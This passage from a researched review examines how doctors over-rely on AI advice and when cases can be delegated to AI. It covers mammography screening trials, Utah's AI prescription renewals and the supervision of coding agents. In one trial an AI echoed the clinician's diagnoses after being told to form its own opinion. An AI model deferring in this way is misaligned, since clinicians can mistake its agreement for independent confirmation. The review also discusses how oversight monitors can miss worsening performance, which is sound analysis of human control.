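| Useless drug: effectiveness rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about ten fewer of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive. The drug added 50 percentage points to each patient's chance of recovery, so about five fewer recovered.

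The ratings are better evidence of whether the doctors learned than the treatment figures are, because the doctors gave them after seeing all 60 results. The treatment figures include the early patients, when a doctor had only the label to go on, so they don't show on their own that the doctors failed to learn.

Doctors may miss the AI's errors partly because following its labels produces results that seem to confirm them. A doctor who treated patients at the average rates in the first experiment would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, but only about 14 of the others. The difference would seem to support the AI, but it would arise only because the doctor withheld the drug from more of the others. A fair comparison would include only patients who took the drug, and about 70% of them recovered whatever their label.

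This can't explain the second experiment, in which about 21 of 30 patients recovered under each label, however many the doctor treated. But a doctor who remembered only the patients who took the drug and got better would have counted about 16 with the "highly sensitive" label and eight with the other. Vinas and colleagues call the result an illusion of causality, in which a treatment seems to work because doctors often give it and patients often recover. The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients are also close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some doctors may have reported that figure and ignored the untreated patients, whose similar recovery rate showed that the drug was useless.

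The doctors had some excuse for believing the labels. Nobody told them whether the AI had been tested, they knew nothing else about the disease, and medical training teaches most doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Sixty patients were also too few to rule out a modest real difference between the labels. If a doctor gives the drug to 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, the two groups' recovery rates will often differ by 14 percentage points through chance alone. The doctors had less excuse for rating the drug highly, since it did nothing.

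In the first experiment, the doctors also rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted how strongly the labels affected their treatment decisions. If that holds in practice, a hospital that surveyed its doctors about their trust in AI could easily miss those who followed it too closely.

The experiments had no group of doctors who saw the same labels from a human source, so they can't show that the AI's involvement made the doctors more trusting. The researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, without presenting the labels as the work of an AI. People may just be slow to question any label an apparent authority has put on a patient.

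### Advice from a machine or a colleague

A randomised study of internal medicine faculty also suggests that the source of advice matters little. The doctors rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's and adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they believed it came from, according to *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026). This counts against the idea that doctors are either especially averse to algorithms or in awe of them.

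Adopting the two kinds of advice equally often is appropriate only if they are equally likely to be right, and the study's main comparison doesn't address that. Even if they are, doctors might need to check them differently, because a language model may cite a test that nobody performed, which a specialist who misreads a case will rarely do.

### How far experience protects

*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, describes the best-known experiment on automation bias in doctors, a 2023 study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each one looked on the standard scale. They also saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. That rating was always correct for the first ten mammograms, to make the product credible, and then wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

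| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong. The drop in accuracy somewhat overstates the harm, because the comparison is with mammograms on which a correct suggestion may have helped. Without any suggestion, radiologists might have scored below 80%.

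These results could be compatible with the experiment in which radiologists gave an AI's evidence too little weight, although the two seem to conflict. A doctor who moves part of the way towards every suggestion relies too little on the good ones and too much on the bad ones.

Seniority also mattered in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), in which doctors diagnosed ear conditions from images, then saw an AI's diagnosis and could change their answer. They made 1,300 assessments and initially disagreed with the AI in 499. Professors accepted its answer in 66% of their disagreements, senior residents in 84% and junior residents in 80%. When professors rejected the AI's answer, their final diagnosis was right in 11 of 26 cases, and when junior residents did, theirs was right in 8 of 48.

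The doctors corrected 384 wrong diagnoses after seeing the AI's output and abandoned 46 right ones, so the AI helped far more often than it hurt. Its output contradicted the doctor's correct diagnosis in only 13 of those 46 cases. In the other 33, it supported the correct diagnosis and the doctor changed it anyway, so those mistakes were not automation bias.

We can also use these counts to roughly estimate appropriate reliance. When the doctor's first answer was right and the AI contradicted it, the doctor kept the right answer about 70% of the time. When the doctor was wrong and the AI was right, the doctor switched at least 84% of the time. These doctors did far better than the mammogram readers, perhaps because their AI was real and usually right when it disagreed with them, whereas Dratsch and colleagues chose the mammogram AI's errors in advance.

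### Planted errors in a language model's advice

Wrong answers are harder to notice when they come from a language model, because it can generate arguments for them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six written cases, with the usual medical references and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

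In *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, Bihorac (2026) describes one of the errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day, and a blood test had found antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a disease that interferes with signals from nerves to muscles. The altered advice suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells, and supported this with an electrical muscle test result that was not in the case.

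Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered advice averaged 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after adjusting for other differences. Since the altered advice contained errors in only half of the cases, the loss on those cases was probably closer to 28 points. The physician's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the average includes physicians who never looked at the bad advice.

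Everyone in the trial had taken the training course, so, as Bihorac points out, we can't tell how much it helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, is therefore wrong to report the trial as showing that training made no difference to automation bias.

The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so it doesn't show how many of the mistakes the physicians would have made anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) included a comparison without visible AI advice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, while an AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. In some consultations, chosen at random, the software showed the doctor these suggestions. In the rest, it only recorded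 them.

When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56% of cases when the doctor could see the suggestion and 39% when they couldn't. A hard case can mislead a doctor and a machine in the same way, so more than two-thirds of the matches that look like deference would have happened without any advice. The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance (p = 0.09), though a study this small could detect only a large effect.

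The assistant helped overall. Doctors could list up to three diagnoses, and their lists included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions, compared with 62.3% without them. But the doctors in the comparison group couldn't look anything up, which makes the gain look larger than it would in a normal clinic. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

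Doctors can miss most of a machine's errors and still be better off with it if the errors are rare. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the advice is wrong, *h* the harm it does in those cases and *b* the benefit of sound advice in the rest. Advice helps on average if:

(1 − *e*)*b* > *eh*

If wrong advice lowers performance by 28 points and half of the advice is wrong, as in the Pakistani trial, sound advice would have to raise performance by 28 points to offset the loss. But *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a study of African primary care, found invented or inaccurate content in only 3.4% of 1,469 responses. At that rate, sound advice would need to add only about one point. The comparison is rough because an invented detail may be less harmful than a wrong diagnosis, and doctors may check less carefully when errors are rare. The mammogram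 experiment began with ten correct suggestions to produce this drop in vigilance.

So automation bias is a weak argument for taking a good AI away from doctors, but a much better one against relying on doctors to make a bad AI safe.

### Who should answer first

One natural remedy is to make doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. They would then have their own opinion to compare with it, and would have to notice if they changed their minds.

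Interest in how physicians and language models should work together grew after a 2024 trial in which a model alone outscored physicians who had access to it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024), which reported the trial, suggested that the physicians lacked skill in questioning the model. According to *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025), a later trial found that chatbots improved physicians' decisions about patient care, but the physicians spent more time on each case.

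Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same written cases to compare clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer with clinicians who saw the AI's answer first. This is the trial in which the AI wrote a comparison of its own diagnosis with the clinician's. Clinicians who answered first entered their answer into the system along with the case.

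| | AI first | Clinician first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Enjoyed working with the tool | 96% | 98% |

Clinicians working with the AI did not beat the AI alone in either order. The differences in overall score and time between the two orders could be due to chance. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most affect a patient (p = 0.026). When the researchers left out six clinicians who hadn't followed the instructions, those who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's took 92 seconds longer per case, or about 15%.

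The AI in this trial was usually right, so the results are only limited evidence against committing first. A safeguard against over-reliance makes people less ready to accept advice, which lowers accuracy when the advice is good and raises it when the advice is bad. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial could measure the harm of committing first better than the benefit. A better trial would vary both whether doctors commit before seeing the advice and whether the advice is correct.

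Letting the clinician go first also caused an unexpected problem. The AI could read the clinician's answer and tended to agree with it, even though the researchers had told it to disregard that answer and form its own opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor who sees the AI agree may take this as independent confirmation when it is partly based on the doctor's own answer. The obvious fix is to have the AI produce its diagnosis without access to the doctor's, and reveal it only after the doctor has answered.

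Answering before seeing independent advice gives doctors limited protection against errors in that advice. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin conditions, saw what they believed was an AI's opinion and then answered again. When the opinion was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and the share of correct treatment plans by 29, while the doctors' confidence rose. The study had no group that saw the AI's opinion at the start, and some doctors might have done worse that way.

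Making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can also lead doctors to stick to their mistakes. In the hospital Lebovitz and colleagues studied, the breast and bone-age radiologists always reached their own diagnosis first, and they usually kept it after seeing the AI's. The best reason for a hospital to record doctors' first answers may be that it can then measure whether they rely on the AI appropriately.

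### Explanations, uncertainty and delay

Software could instead explain its answers to help doctors see where it went wrong. In experiments with doctors, such explanations have mostly been disappointing. In a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, which Bihorac summarises, 457 American clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used did little to restore their accuracy.

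Written explanations have done no better. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians, but not specialists, diagnose rare blood diseases. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit, and adding the model's reasoning didn't restore it. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 111 medical students correct explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, and the correct ones didn't significantly improve accuracy.

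This makes sense because the model that produces a wrong answer also produces the argument for it. An explanation helps a doctor catch the error only if it contains something the doctor can check. Doctors in the Pakistani trial could easily check the imaginary muscle test by rereading the case, which contained no such result. A wrong conclusion drawn from real results is much harder to spot. Ashoo argues that to verify an AI's medical advice, a doctor has to confirm that its sources exist, that it has interpreted them correctly and that its conclusion follows from them for this patient. These checks involve most of the work the AI was meant to save.

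Another proposal is for the software to show how uncertain it is, so that doctors know which answers to check. Everett and colleagues recommend this for future systems, but few trials have measured whether it protects doctors from wrong advice. Radiologists did worse with CheXpert's predictions when the probability was in the middle of the range, so showing uncertainty may help only doctors who know what to do with a doubtful score. It also can't help with errors the system makes confidently.

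Software could also hold back its advice for a set time, which would give doctors a chance to think without making them write down an answer. There is little trial evidence on this for doctors either. A 30-second delay would hardly matter to a doctor who spends ten minutes on a case, but it would take up a sixth of the time of a radiologist who has three minutes.

### What written cases leave out

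Most of these experiments used written or simulated cases, and many clinicians would object that this makes doctors look more gullible than they are. In a clinic, doctors can ask another question, order a test or consult a colleague, and they know that a mistake could kill someone. They can also see a patient grimace and hear laboured breathing, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* points out, while a chatbot has only a summary of the symptoms. Participants given the same summary lack much of the extra information they would normally use to catch the chatbot's errors.

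This objection is strongest against the experiments with false labels, because the doctors there had no patient history and no knowledge of the disease, and could only give the drug or withhold it. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to real decisions. The objection is weaker against the mammogram study, because radiologists normally work from images, although they would usually also have earlier scans and the patient's records.

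The evidence that higher stakes make doctors more careful is weak. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians looked for false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o. They found 15.8% of the false statements, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better in scenarios where a mistake would have been more dangerous. The danger was hypothetical, though, and experienced doctors might have found more.

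Real clinics also have pressures that experiments leave out. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, while some radiologists have under three. A doctor in practice may fear a lawsuit for ignoring a warning, and colleagues may be reading the same AI-written summary. The radiologists who used blood-clot software in their daily work rejected fewer of its findings over time, so practice with a system doesn't always make doctors more sceptical of it.

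The most direct evidence from patient care comes from an older technology, machines that record the heart's electrical activity and print a suggested diagnosis with the trace. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted the machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. As a result, 10% of the patients received drugs they didn't need. The clinicians caught far more of the errors than the mammogram readers did, but they could check the diagnosis against the trace.

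Researchers cannot ethically plant wrong diagnoses in real patients' records, so to get better evidence they have to study errors that happen by accident, as they did in Allegheny County. For that, hospitals would need to keep the software's original advice and the doctor's first opinion alongside the final diagnosis, and later find out which was right.

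## Should whole cases be handed to the machine? Screening, prescribing and coding

Checking every answer a machine gives takes doctors a lot of time, and it gives patients only limited protection if doctors overlook many of the machine's errors. A hospital could instead decide in advance which cases the software may handle alone and leave the rest to doctors. Supporters of delegation think experts exercise control best when making that decision, because they can study the software's record over thousands of cases without patients waiting. Opponents want experts to keep a say in every case. Any rule for dividing cases will sometimes give the machine one it gets wrong, and a doctor who never sees that case can't correct it.

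### Learning when to defer

Computer scientists call one way of dividing cases "learning to defer", a term from Madras, Pitassi and Zemel's *Predict Responsibly* (2018). The software learns from past cases how often it is wrong about each kind of case, and how often the human expert is. It passes a case to the expert if:

expected human error + cost of the human's time < expected machine error

All three quantities must be in the same unit. If a hospital would accept two more wrong diagnoses in every 100 scans to save its doctors from reading those scans, the doctor's time on each scan counts as a 2% chance of error.

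| Scan | Software's error | Doctor's error | Doctor's error plus time | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lungs | 1% | 1% | 3% | Software |
| A shadow that may be a scar | 30% | 10% | 12% | Doctor |
| A badly blurred image | 40% | 45% | 47% | Software |

With 100 scans of each kind, the software alone would get 71 of the 300 wrong, and doctors alone would get 56 wrong. Dividing the scans by the rule would reduce the errors to 51, and doctors would read only 100 scans.

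A simpler system would pass on whichever cases the software was least sure about. It would send doctors the blurred images first, although doctors do even worse with them than the software does. (A sensible hospital would take another scan.)

Information that only the doctor can get is harder to fit into the rule. The software has no data on whether a patient once injured a lung, but it can learn that doctors do better on shadows of this kind, probably because they ask the patient. When a scan looks ordinary but the patient has just told the doctor something alarming, the software has no such clue, so it has to assign the decision without the facts that would make the doctor's judgment valuable.

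Christian Leibig and colleagues tested a similar division on stored mammograms in 2022. Their software cleared the scans it was confident were normal and helped a radiologist with the others. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* gives the results:

| Who decided | Cancers correctly identified | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average radiologist, unaided | 87.2% | 93.4% |
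| Software and radiologist, dividing the scans | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The software was worse than the radiologists on both measures, yet the two together did better than either alone. It can therefore be worth giving a machine some of the experts' cases even if it doesn't outperform them overall. However, this result was calculated from old scans, and no radiologist had worked under the arrangement. The same is true of Agarwal and colleagues' policy for chest X-rays, in which few cases went to a radiologist who had seen the AI's prediction.

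### One radiologist instead of two

Breast screening is an obvious place to try delegation. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, although about 97% of the images are normal, according to the software company Vara (cited in Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*).

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson et al., 2025). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to screening supported by Transpara, a program that scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1–9, and two read those scored 10, about 7% of the total.

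The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. Transpara also marked suspicious spots on the riskier images, but the radiologists were supposed to display these marks only after they had read the image themselves. The software determined only how many radiologists read the images, and the radiologists made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for more tests.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

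| | Screening with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that the rate was no more than 20% higher.

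The benefit to patients is less certain than the 29% suggests. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the interval rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of tumours, so the women who had standard screening probably still had undetected tumours corresponding to most of the other 65. Some of those would have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding such tumours with AI led to unnecessary treatment. Somewhat reassuringly, many of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours, and AI did not increase detection of the mildest, non-invasive kind.

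The software labelled about 1% of examinations as extra high risk. The researchers told the radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues cite this as evidence that radiologists should have the final say. Some of the rejected warnings may have been right, but automatically recalling all 3,800 women with a score of 10 would have more than tripled the number of recalls.

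MASAI is therefore strong evidence that software can replace the second radiologist on most scans. It didn't test whether software can replace both.

### Scans that software tags as normal

The German PRAIM study comes closer to addressing that question. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use Vara's software. Two radiologists still read every scan and made the final decisions.

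The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal before anyone read them, and it provided a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. The safety net alert appeared only if a radiologist had read one of these scans and called it normal. It showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists accepted about half of the alerts they saw, which led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers.

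In PRAIM, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. But PRAIM was not randomised. Some radiologists used Vara's viewer to read the scans tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer initially lacked a useful zoom function. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical correction for this habit. PRAIM's second author, Stefan Bunk, co-founded Vara. The randomised MASAI trial found a difference in the same direction, which makes PRAIM's result more believable.

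Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, the recall rate would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read.

In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of the women with these results and found 20 cancers, or about one for every 95 recalls, compared with one for every six among the other examinations. If the software had closed the cases itself, 20 women would have been diagnosed later, and nearly 1,900 would have been spared a frightening call and further tests. Radiologists would also have done about 300,000 fewer readings and could have spent that time on women more likely to have cancer.

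The radiologists may have found fewer of these cancers because of the tag. Where neither radiologist used Vara's viewer, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had classed as normal without showing them the result. That was nearly twice the rate in the AI group. Radiologists using the viewer typically spent 16 seconds on a scan tagged as normal and 30 seconds on an unclassified one. The evidence is weak because the number of cancers is small and the groups weren't randomised. If the tag does have this effect, keeping doctors on the easy cases is a weaker safeguard than a hospital would expect.

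### Scans that nobody reads

In the Spanish AITIC trial of 31,301 women in Córdoba, researchers tested a strategy in which the AI system Transpara cleared low-risk mammograms by itself and two radiologists read the rest with its help. According to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, published by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, every scan also had a standard double reading, so the researchers could test the strategy without leaving any scan unread.

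The strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, according to a summary of the trial by the Institut national du cancer (2026). The recall rate rose by 14.8% and did not meet the trial's criterion for being no worse than usual screening. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that it rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. For every 1,000 women, the strategy found one more cancer and recalled seven more women. Many screening programmes might accept that trade-off, but it is less favourable than that of MASAI, which found 76 more cancers with 83 more recalls.

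The rise in detection came entirely from the third of scans that radiologists still read, since the software reported all the others as normal. The trial therefore combined a gain from AI assistance with a possible loss from leaving scans unread. The combination worked, but a programme with enough radiologists could get the gain without that risk by giving them the same help on every scan.

In September 2026, Vara (2026) announced that its software had received a CE mark, which allows a product to be sold in the European Union, for reporting clearly normal screening mammograms with no radiologist involved. It was the first breast AI to receive such a certification. At least one radiologist must still read each of the remaining scans. The certificate permits this use, but national programmes decide whether to adopt it.

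Constantin points out that PRAIM tested a different way of using the software. Radiologists in PRAIM read every scan, so its closest evidence on the new use is the calculation about leaving scans unread. That calculation is fairly persuasive on missed cancers. Tumours that the radiologists also overlooked would have gone undetected either way, so delegation loses only those that they would have caught. The calculation is weaker evidence of how the software will perform when hospitals buy new equipment or their patients change.

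Vara's answer is a monitoring system called ATMON, which sets the threshold for clearing scans at each site and tracks changes in equipment and daily performance. If the changes exceed set limits, all the site's scans go back to radiologists. Vara describes this as the continuous human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require. The people overseeing the system watch statistics about a site and have no say in any particular woman's result.

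A monitor of this kind could quickly detect that the software was suddenly clearing 75% of scans instead of 57%. Detecting that it was missing more cancers would take much longer, because many of the women affected wouldn't be diagnosed for a year or two. A hospital that delegates cases because of the software's good record needs a way to find out when that record gets worse.

Women also mention symptoms at screening, such as a lump, that software can't take into account if it analyses only the image. In MASAI's AI group, radiologists recalled 169 women, about 15% of all recalls, because of reported symptoms. Vara's certificate excludes patients with symptoms, but a programme would need a reliable way to identify women who mention a symptom at a routine appointment before the software clears their scans.

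### Prescription renewals in Utah

Autonomous prescribing began with only renewing prescriptions. In a pilot announced in January 2026, Utah allowed an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy terms.

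A patient proves their identity on a website. The chatbot asks about their medicines and medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, the system can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy. Otherwise, it transfers the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the system to renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed professional has already prescribed it. The system may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the pilot also leaves out higher-risk medicines and those that need regular laboratory tests. These limits exclude many of the decisions where a doctor would have the most to add.

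Doctors' involvement is meant to decrease in three phases. In the first, they review 250 patients' renewals before anything reaches a pharmacy. In the second, they review the next 1,000 patients' renewals after they reach the pharmacy. The third phase then begins. According to Healthesystems, pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI and may refer any of them to a doctor. This gives pharmacists as well as doctors a way to override the AI, but a pharmacist who has never met the patient may have little reason to use it.

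Results from the pilot's first five months appeared in May 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI passed the other 28% to a physician without recommending renewal. By itself, it would have renewed about 72 of every 100 requests, including six or seven that a physician didn't endorse.

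Six or seven disagreements in 100 seems high for work that Doctronic presents as routine, but the figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. Two doctors reviewing the same request might disagree just as often, and a busy clinic may renew prescriptions with hardly any review. A disagreement could mean that the AI had made a dangerous mistake or that the physician wanted to see the patient first. To find out, the state would need independent doctors to judge a sample of requests without seeing the AI's recommendation.

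The reviewing physicians saw the system's suggestion, and doctors often follow such suggestions, so the 91% figure may overstate how often they would have reached the same decision on their own. The physicians also worked for Doctronic. The state's Office of AI Policy has begun an independent review.

When the pilot began, physician groups warned that it could put patients at risk (Fortune, 2026). Utah's Medical Licensing Board later asked the state to suspend it. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, the AI office replied that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician reviewing every recommendation. That is a good answer for the patients enrolled so far, but it doesn't address the later phases, when a drug may reach the patient before any doctor has looked at the request.

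Waiting for a doctor's review can also harm patients. Medical Economics quotes Doctronic's argument that patients who wait three weeks to see a doctor may miss doses of their blood pressure medicine and risk a stroke. The deferral rule should add this harm to the cost of the doctor's time on its left-hand side. The case for delegation is therefore stronger in rural areas with few doctors and weaker where patients can get a renewal the same day.

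A renewal can look harmless even when something has changed that the patient hasn't noticed or doesn't think worth mentioning. A doctor who has treated someone for years might see that they have lost weight, while the chatbot has only the database and what the patient tells it. But delegating the renewal loses such information only if the doctor would have had it, and a doctor who renews a prescription from a list of electronic requests doesn't see the patient either.

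Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he expects the system to take over many routine tasks, including ordering tests and analysing the results. The evidence from renewals wouldn't justify that expansion, because interpreting a new test result requires the kind of judgment the present limits were designed to exclude.

### Supervising coding agents

Programmers have delegated much more to machines than doctors have. A coding agent is a language model that can read a program's files, write code and run commands. Its user can approve each action before it happens, or let the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong.

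*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent. New users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The study also counted interruptions per turn, which is the work the agent does in response to one message. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

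These two changes are consistent, because users who approve every action can stop a mistake by refusing permission and rarely need to interrupt, while users who no longer approve each one can step in only by interrupting. Experienced users had apparently moved from checking each step to watching the work as a whole, though the logs don't record how attentively they watched. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it before they became experienced, which would make experience seem to increase trust more than it does.

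The agent controlled part of its own supervision. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask the user a question more than twice as often as users interrupted it. This is a form of deferral, and its usual weakness is that the agent can ask for help only when it detects that it needs help.

Surveys and observation suggest that professionals keep control of the decisions they care about most. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang et al., 2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99. The developers valued agents for their speed but kept control of the software's design and used their expertise to direct and check the work. They delegated tasks within a project rather than the whole project.

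There is some evidence that this involvement improves results. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) observed 19 developers using an agent on 33 unresolved problems in software they had worked on before. The developers solved about half, and those who worked through a problem with the agent in stages succeeded more often than those who handed over the whole problem at once. The developers chose how to work, so those who went step by step may have been more skilled or had easier problems. Agents have also improved so much since then that handing over a whole task is now far more likely to succeed.

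In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a controlled experiment by Gaole He and colleagues, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent first wrote a step-by-step plan, which users could edit. It then carried out each step in a simulated environment, and users could also be involved at that stage.

He and colleagues found that the agent worked well when it had a good plan and people helped carry it out where necessary. But people easily misjudged how far to trust an agent whose plan merely looked plausible. A user who approves a plausible but faulty plan may supervise every step carefully and still get the wrong result. Reviewing a plan is an attractive form of human control because it is quicker than approving dozens of actions, but the user must spot a mistake before seeing any of its consequences. The experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo,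 which is several generations behind current models and made many more mistakes that people could usefully correct.

Code is also easier to check and undo than most delegated work. A developer can let the agent finish, then run automatic tests, compare the code with the previous version and undo the changes if necessary. A woman whose scan was wrongly cleared can't recover the lost year. But some of an agent's actions are hard to undo, such as deleting a customer database or sending a payment. It makes sense to require approval only for those few actions, because users who have to approve everything may approve a dangerous command as hastily as the harmless ones before it.

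### Separate roles for doctors and AI

Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol (2025), in *Beyond Assistance*, argue that radiology should separate the work of the doctor from that of the AI instead of having both interpret the same image. Rajpurkar was also one of the researchers behind the experiment in which CheXpert's predictions failed to help radiologists on average. If doctors give an AI's opinion the wrong weight, the two propose arrangements in which they seldom have to weigh it:

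- The AI works first, for instance by collecting the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
- The radiologist interprets the image first, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The hospital allocates whole cases, so that the AI handles clear ones and radiologists handle complex ones.

The first two arrangements save time and leave the diagnosis to the doctor, who keeps real control. They also avoid giving a patient's scan to a machine that lacks the patient's history. But they don't use the AI's ability to find disease, which is a serious loss if the AI is better at it than the doctor. Allocating cases uses that ability, but leaves nobody to catch the AI's mistakes on the cases it handles.

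The screening studies suggest that completely separating the roles of doctor and AI would go too far. Under PRAIM's safety net, the radiologist and the AI judged the same scan, which led to 204 diagnoses that the radiologist had been about to miss. The alert came after the radiologist's own reading, concerned one visible area and appeared on fewer than 1% of examinations, so radiologists had the means and the time to check it. Those conditions may matter more than whether the roles are separate.

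Another possible drawback of allocating cases is that it changes the work left to humans. A radiologist who reads every scan sees mostly healthy tissue and can compare a doubtful image with hundreds of ordinary ones. If the machine takes the easy scans, the radiologist loses that context, as well as the rest that easy scans provide between difficult decisions. The deferral rule is based on the assumption that a doctor's error rate on a case does not depend on which other cases the doctor reads, which may be wrong.

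Cancer is also more common among the scans left for radiologists. AITIC's strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, all of them in the third or so of scans that radiologists read, where the rate was about 20 per 1,000. People tend to miss rare things more often than common ones when searching, so radiologists might find more cancers in this smaller group, though they might also raise more false alarms.

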